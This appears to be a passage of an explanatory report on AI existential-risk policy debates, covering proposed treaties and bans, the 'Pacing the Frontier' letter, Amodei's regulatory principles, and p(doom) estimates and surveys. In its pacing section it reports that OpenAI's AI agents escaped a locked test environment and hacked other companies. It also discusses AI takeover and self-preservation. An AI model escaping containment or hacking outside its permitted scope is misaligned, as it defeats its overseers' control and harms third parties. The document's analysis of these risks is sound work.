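The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Its staff have drafted a treaty to do this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so governments need not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to support the treaty. They compare this with nuclear power, which governments already regulate strictly for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They reject licensing as a substitute because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either.

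Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing used to train AI models, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The coalition would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any training above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI systems.

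Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also say the political will for it does not exist. A country that stopped alone would gain little. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Better algorithms are a further problem because they let developers achieve more with the same computing power. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

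A shorter statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, has drawn far more support. It would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. About 65,000 people soon signed, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The signatories need not all want an outright ban like the one in MIRI's treaty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told The Daily Beast that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

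In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an outright ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to do so. His bill with Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with no exception for a future scientific consensus, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

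*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Both tests would be hard to apply, because AI already beats nearly everyone at some mental tasks and does worse than most people at others, and nobody has a safe way to test whether a system could overthrow humanity. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Sanders responded to the objection that China would carry on regardless by citing the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

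Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Slowing down without stopping

Supporters of "pacing" want AI to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The idea gained force in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help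 building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. It did not call for a slowdown at that point.

The employees said they turned to the government because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, even if every lab would prefer that all of them slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this problem, the prisoner's dilemma.

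The letter's cautious wording attracted signatories with very different aims. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects their explanations. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted countries to be able to agree on a slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". Another, Dean Ball, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A rough estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts is that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

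Soares thought the statement far too soft. It opens by saying that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers announcing only that better commutes are not guaranteed, when some of them put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent. The authorities would close such a bridge at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak but defended the vagueness because a blunter text would have lost signatures.

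Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

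In November he set out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee.
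- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

One possible speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Stanton reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model from November to January. The gap between 14 and 60 days is consistent with Amodei's own argument that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector could put the public at risk.

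Foreign rivals are harder to deal with. Amodei wants to keep China from getting chips, remote computing and stolen model weights while seeking its cooperation on safety. Export controls might give American labs room to slow down, but China has little reason to help enforce a pace that would preserve its disadvantage. In the United States, the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

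### Building carefully, or walking out

Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to forgo, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Several organisations can already build such systems, so he thinks a careful company does more good by taking part than by abstaining. He calls the way it influences competitors a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

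He admits the main difficulty, which is that a careful company has the most influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. His evidence that the approach works is mostly his own account of his own company. Joe Benton, who worked at the same company, reaches a less favourable verdict in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He left for METR, which evaluates the labs from outside.

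In October 2026 Bengio asked others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which he addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he suspected that lab employees were reasoning the same way. He thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of shipping the next model. He also rejected the argument that an American lab must build advanced AI before China does, since he thought neither country was ready to build it safely.

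Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which they can use for good. If the most worried people leave, less worried ones may replace them. Whether a departure helps therefore depends on how easily a lab can replace the person and on what that person does next. Bengio's answer to the second point is LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. So Bengio, too, thinks careful people should build AI, but he wants them to do it outside companies that answer to shareholders.

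### Resilience, regulation and present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies, would rather prepare society for accidents and attacks than restrict who can build AI. They favour better computer security, stronger defences against disease and closer monitoring of how people use AI. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They also argue that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. However, their approach works when society can withstand harm and recover, so it offers little protection against the permanent losses that worry MIRI.

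Ordinary regulation is a broader category, and people can support it without a settled view on extinction. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and creates a channel for reporting critical incidents. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wants mandatory safeguards and testing. Such rules can win majorities and give governments information they lack, but a company can fully report a dangerous system and still build it. Lawmakers who wrote three of the strongest state laws seem to share this concern. In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to slow down together and described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable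 of preventing such a catastrophe".

Others want international regulation. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports on an October 2026 letter whose signatories also want AI breaches made public. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A global body could address the fear that careful countries will fall behind less careful ones, provided that the United States and China accept its authority, which Guterres cannot compel them to do.

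Some critics of the industry want strict rules because of the harm they say AI already does, rather than existential risk. When the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms came from the choices of companies, not from imagined future minds. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. Present harms have known victims, and regulators can check whether a rule has reduced those harms. But rules for today's products might not cover a dangerous system that a lab had not released.

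A single bill can address both agendas. In March 2026 Sanders introduced *S. 4214* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. That law would have to cover jobs, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity.

### Acceleration and AI successors

Marc Andreessen wants AI developers to go faster. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (also 2023) he argued that companies should build as fast as they can, that existing laws already cover most misuse, and that the greatest danger is China winning. Some who share this outlook call it effective accelerationism.

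The lives AI could save are a serious argument against delay. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, accepts that argument. Unlike Amodei, Andreessen dismisses the risk of catastrophe, so he sees delay as almost pure loss. If he is wrong about the risk, going faster could destroy everything, including the benefits he wants to reach sooner.

Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight, and Cappelletti reports that he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". But his administration has not consistently opposed safeguards. Amodei says a White House accord has since advocated placing evaluators inside the labs.

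A few people would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for this handover instead of fearing it. The best argument for this view is that intelligence and achievement matter wherever they occur, and that humans have no special claim to run the future forever. The usual objections are that the successors might feel nothing and that most people would not have chosen the handover.

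People can welcome AI successors to humanity and still want to develop them slowly. The writer Daniel Faggella hopes that humanity will eventually produce a "worthy successor", and he has a reason to be careful because he cares which successor arrives. He praised "Pacing the Frontier" as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI.

Pope Leo XIV rejects giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, a step that might lead towards a handover to AI. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that this step could obscure human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, from Catholic World News. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He also thought that many of the right ethical principles were already known, but that the world lacked institutions,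 especially international ones, to apply them. None of these views depends on a forecast that AI will cause extinction.

### Where the single scale fails

The scale from "doomer" to "optimist" that people often use to sort the debate predicts policy positions fairly well at its ends but poorly in between. At the ends, Yudkowsky expects everyone to die and wants a halt, while Andreessen sees little danger and wants speed. In between, Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hinton signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but Musk runs a company racing to build it. Scher and colleagues say Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him.

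Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He also says the company has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His estimate makes him a "doomer", yet he works for a company that builds frontier models. Staying makes sense if he expects safety research inside a leading lab to reduce the risk more than leaving would. Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, takes the opposite view of what insiders can achieve.

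Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent would count as an optimist in this debate, but could consistently want a halt. In Soares's analogy, the bridge would close even if every engineer gave the lowest figure. Bengio's statement that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" would rule out a 2 per cent risk as well as a 20 per cent one, although a rule that strict is hard to follow if delay carries catastrophic risks of its own. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also protect against mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so some supporters may not be worried about misaligned AI at all.

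Amodei changed his position on policy without much change in his estimate of the risk. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Over roughly the same period he went from seeing little point in a slowdown to campaigning for one, because he came to think that researchers could use the time and that AI was advancing much faster.

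Asking separately how likely a catastrophe is and what people should do about AI distinguishes such cases. It also places Gebru more sensibly. A scale based only on fear of extinction would put her next to Andreessen because she rejects the extinction claims, even though she wants the law to hold AI companies strictly to account.

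## Putting a number on it: p(doom) and surveys of experts

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's 20 per cent are well-known answers. The term began as shorthand on online forums. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members worried about AI long before the wider public did. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous scientists began issuing warnings. The following year, an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records. Scribner (2026) explained the term to readers of the news site Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and cautioned that people who quote a p(doom) are giving a gut feeling.

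Two people with the same intuition about AI risk can give very different figures for p(doom), because the term doesn't specify what counts as doom or when it would have to happen.

### What an estimate has to state

A usable estimate names the event, sets a time limit and says whether it takes for granted that AI development will continue unhindered.

A person's p(doom) can more than double depending on which outcome it covers. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. Grey and Segerie list his 46 per cent figure alongside estimates from people who meant extinction.

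Deadlines get lost or changed when estimates are repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", then restates it as a risk "by 2030". A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, compared with about 2.6 per cent over four years.

Some estimates also assume that powerful AI will exist. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom), which usually means the chance of human extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction once somebody has built "transformative" AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If extinction could come only through such AI, then

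p(doom) = p(TAI) × p(doom|TAI)

Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century, and a 20 per cent chance of extinction if it arrives, could honestly give a p(doom) of either 10 per cent overall or 20 per cent conditional on its arrival. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI institute, gave 50 per cent in October 2026, assuming that somebody creates superintelligence.

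Estimates also differ in how far they count on people to respond. The pseudonymous developer of the voice program 15.ai puts the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent, expecting humanity to keep finding ways to intervene, so the figure does not show that intervention is unnecessary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used wording that discouraged this assumption. It put a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers to an audience at Harvard, with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. The audience's average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers. The added word may explain part of the gap, but so may the kind of person who attends an event on AI risk and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

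The table compares some well-known estimates on these points.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Time limit | Assumption about development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | Allows for people responding to the danger |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Allows for the chance that nobody builds such AI |
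| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None given | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really really badly" | None given | None given |

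Amodei's first estimate is especially broad. His full remark, reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), combines the danger from the AI model itself with the danger from people, organisations and states. It therefore covers misuse, which Carlsmith's figure leaves out. His later wording, "really really badly", which Understanding AI quotes, might include outcomes short of existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite Bengio's and Amodei's 2023 figures together as evidence that leading figures take the danger seriously. That is a fair use of them, but averaging the two would not give the probability of any specific outcome.

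Lists of p(doom) can also hide how a person arrived at a number. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50 per cent, but that he lowers it to 10 to 20 per cent after considering other people's views. Grey and Segerie give 50 per cent for Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy. His statement in 2022 was much vaguer. He said that if powerful AI came very soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of a takeover were below 10 or above 90 per cent, a range with 50 as its midpoint.

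### Carlsmith's estimate, step by step

Carlsmith's figure is unusual because anyone can take it apart. In 2021 he gave his six premises, from the feasibility of the systems to the badness of the outcome, probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent. Each assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the probability of the whole chain is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

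The running total falls from 65 per cent to 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and finally 5.1 per cent. The third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look useful) and the fifth (that AI's power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone) lower it the most. A reader who finds both slightly more likely than not, and raises them from 40 to 60 per cent, gets a total of 11.6 per cent, while a reader who lowers both to 20 per cent gets 1.3 per cent. Their totals differ ninefold even though they agree on the other four premises. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 per cent.

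Yudkowsky has long objected to this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Most people dislike writing down numbers close to 100 per cent, and over a long chain these underestimates compound. Someone who is 98 per cent sure of each of six steps should be 89 per cent sure of the conclusion, but if they cautiously write 90 per cent each time, they get 53 per cent. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many safeguards have failed, so the next failure is more likely than it looks from today. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out misuse, gradual disempowerment and everything after 2070, so on his own numbers the total risk from AI must be higher than 5 per cent.

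The reply is that the multiplication is sound and the errors are in the inputs, which a careful person can correct. Long chains also make any conclusion look unlikely, including survival. Suppose that survival requires developers to recognise the danger, agree to slow down, find a method of alignment that works and all use it. At 65 per cent for each step, humanity has an 18 per cent chance of surviving, which implies a p(doom) of 82 per cent. The way somebody divided up the problem is not enough reason to believe that figure. A person who tries both a chain leading to doom and a chain leading to survival, and gets answers that don't add up to 100 per cent, knows that at least some of their numbers are wrong.

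### What experts say in surveys

The most widely quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One version of the main question asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who saw it gave a median answer of 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures.

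Other respondents saw slightly different questions. The median stayed at 5 per cent when the question added a limit of 100 years, but rose to 10 per cent when it covered only catastrophes caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Taken together, these answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from one cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid danger to mind. Gizmodo reported a 5 per cent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the figure from the general question with the wording about control and omits disempowerment.

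In a separate question, respondents judged how good or bad the long-run effects would be if AI outperformed humans at every task. Thirty-eight per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that, depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

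These figures are now three years old and predate today's AI agents. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they would come "soon". In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so we can't infer their p(doom) from this result. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that quotes these surveys, so their answer is hardly an independent opinion.

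People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. As with Christiano's estimates, these figures depend heavily on which outcomes they include. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment much more likely, adding that it might not make the future bad.

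In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London deliberately avoided probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, about 4 per cent. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6 per cent, followed by general misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk. Among respondents, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks.

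The 3 per cent slightly understates concern about existential risk, because some related answers were put in other categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0 per cent, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0 per cent. Her example of disempowerment is an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI grows more capable, which many philosophers would count as an existential risk. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4 per cent, which is still less than the share who named malicious use.

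For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, after emailing 1,090. He found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, tend to think that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving system, and want advanced AI sooner. People in the other see future AI as an agent that humans may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap. While 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

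Field also tested people's knowledge of safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, which is central to Carlsmith's argument. 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (His summary says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which cannot be right if the other 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, though the most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Field infers that explaining the concepts better would help. It might, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety than people who think the subject is fantasy. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field attended.

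### How 3, 5 and 25 per cent fit together

The UCL figure is a share of people, while the other two are probabilities. If 100 researchers each saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment but worried more about misinformation, their median answer in a survey of probabilities would be 5 per cent, but none of them would name extinction in a survey of greatest worries. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a headline that followed Nature's report of the UCL survey in April 2026, is therefore wrong, because 3 per cent is the share who worry about it most.

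The gap between 5 and 25 per cent mainly reflects who was surveyed. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published in certain places, and most of them work on ordinary technical problems. The summit's organisers invited people who had already decided that existential risks deserved their attention, so higher estimates are to be expected and shouldn't be taken as the typical view of AI researchers. The attendees may know the arguments better, but they are also the people those arguments convinced. The later date may also explain some of the difference.

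Still, the first comparison is puzzling. By most measures, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is worse than a near-certainty of more misinformation. If a typical researcher really believes the 5 per cent figure, why doesn't it dominate their worries? Some may think they can do more about nearer problems, and people generally worry more about what they can already see. Many respondents may also not be confident in their 5 per cent figure, having produced it to answer a survey question.

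### Criticisms of the surveys, and Katja Grace's replies

The criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the 2023 results, centers on that last possibility. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that AI would one day surpass people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

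Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question behind the 38 per cent, but not to the one that produced the 5 per cent median, which has no such condition. Grace adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues have a deeper objection to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as though they had special insight into the future and leaves them no room to frame the risks themselves. Their open question gives researchers that room, but it cannot measure how likely they think extinction is.

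Critics also question who answers these surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she ignores most emails from strangers asking her to do extra work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard", and notes that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics point to funding from the effective altruism movement, some of whose donors have also supported campaigns about AI's existential risks.

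Grace defends the AI Impacts survey in detail. About 15 per cent of those who received an invitation took part, a much higher rate than UCL's. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to push an agenda, and their median was also 5 per cent. She also says that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little incentive to please donors.

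The check on uninterested respondents makes it much less likely that the result came from people who were already very worried about AI. It is less useful for addressing any bias from people who thought the survey was silly and deleted the email. Grace thinks there were few such people, based on a tiny informal poll, but admits that she cannot rule out this kind of bias.

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, which is the hardest criticism of these estimates to answer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and people with excellent records in short-term forecasting, estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million, near the bottom, to 37 per cent, near the top. Small changes in how a question is presented can also change the answers enormously. In one experiment that Grace discusses, researchers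 first gave people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than without these changes.

Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, not 5, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. But she agrees that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody knows how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. She defends a more modest use of them. Thousands of answers show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk, which people used to deny. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, even if they never write it down. Dietterich would rather fund careful studies of each risk, which is compatible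 with Grace's defence.

### Would you board the plane?

Campaigners like to make these percentages vivid by comparing AI to an unsafe aircraft or car. In 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors asked newspaper readers whether they would board an aircraft if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 per cent chance of a crash. Winnerman (2026) writes in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that nobody would allow a car on the road "at those odds".

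Like Soares's bridge, the plane comparison shows that people should not wait for proof of disaster before they act. If half the engineers were worried and half were not, their disagreement alone would be a reason to delay take-off. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a nervous passenger can refuse to board but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence.

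The aircraft analogy treats two kinds of probability as one. If a type of aircraft crashes on one flight in ten, a thousand flights will produce about a hundred wrecks that anyone can count. Engineers also know from long experience how wings and engines fail. An AI researcher's 10 per cent is a degree of belief about an event that will happen once or not at all and involves a machine nobody has built. If humanity is still flourishing in 2100, that will count heavily against Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent, but it will hardly help anyone choose between 10 per cent and LeCun's 0.01 per cent. The maiden flight of a new design would be a closer match, but even then engineers have tested the parts and only the test pilots are at risk.

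Passengers also lose little by staying at the gate, while delaying AI could lead to deaths or let another developer expose the same people to the risk. Engineers are still working on AI, so its design can change, and some estimates of p(doom) already account for the possibility that they will succeed.

Shendruk is right that p(doom) "isn't backed by data", but this applies to low estimates, such as LeCun's, as much as to high ones, such as Yudkowsky's. The uncertainty matters for a decision only if the decision would change within the plausible range. Growiec and Prettner model how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and find that even a low probability justifies substantial spending on safety research. That conclusion is fairly robust, but whether society should give up transformative AI altogether depends on their assumptions about the value of extra wealth.

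In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers reaches a similar view without settling on a p(doom). He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct only if he means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10 per cent to 9.9. Cutting the risk by a thousandth of itself would save about 800,000 lives on average if the risk were 10 per cent, and about 80,000 if it were 1 per cent.

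## What the public believes, and how the question changes the answer

In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the likeliest cause of human extinction from a short list, and 4 per cent chose AI. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked Americans how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 63 per cent said the risk was at least moderate. The gap is due mainly to the different questions, rather than to the more than three years of AI progress and alarming news between the polls. In April 2023 YouGov also found that 46 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race.

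The pollsters were measuring different things. People may believe that AI will probably end humanity but feel little concern, perhaps because they expect it to happen long after they die. Others may express concern when a pollster raises the subject but never think of it otherwise, or think of it often and still base their vote on the cost of living. Salience, or how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them, can be low even when belief and concern are high.

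The table below gives some of the best-known US results. The figures from Public First's poll for Politico come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and those from YouGov's survey for Yahoo News come from the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument, a US magazine that commissions its own polls, published *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people to name threats without giving them a list, and Rethink Priorities cites its results in a later study of British opinion.

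| What it measures | Who asked, and when | Question, in substance | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 1,770 adults | 53% very or somewhat likely |
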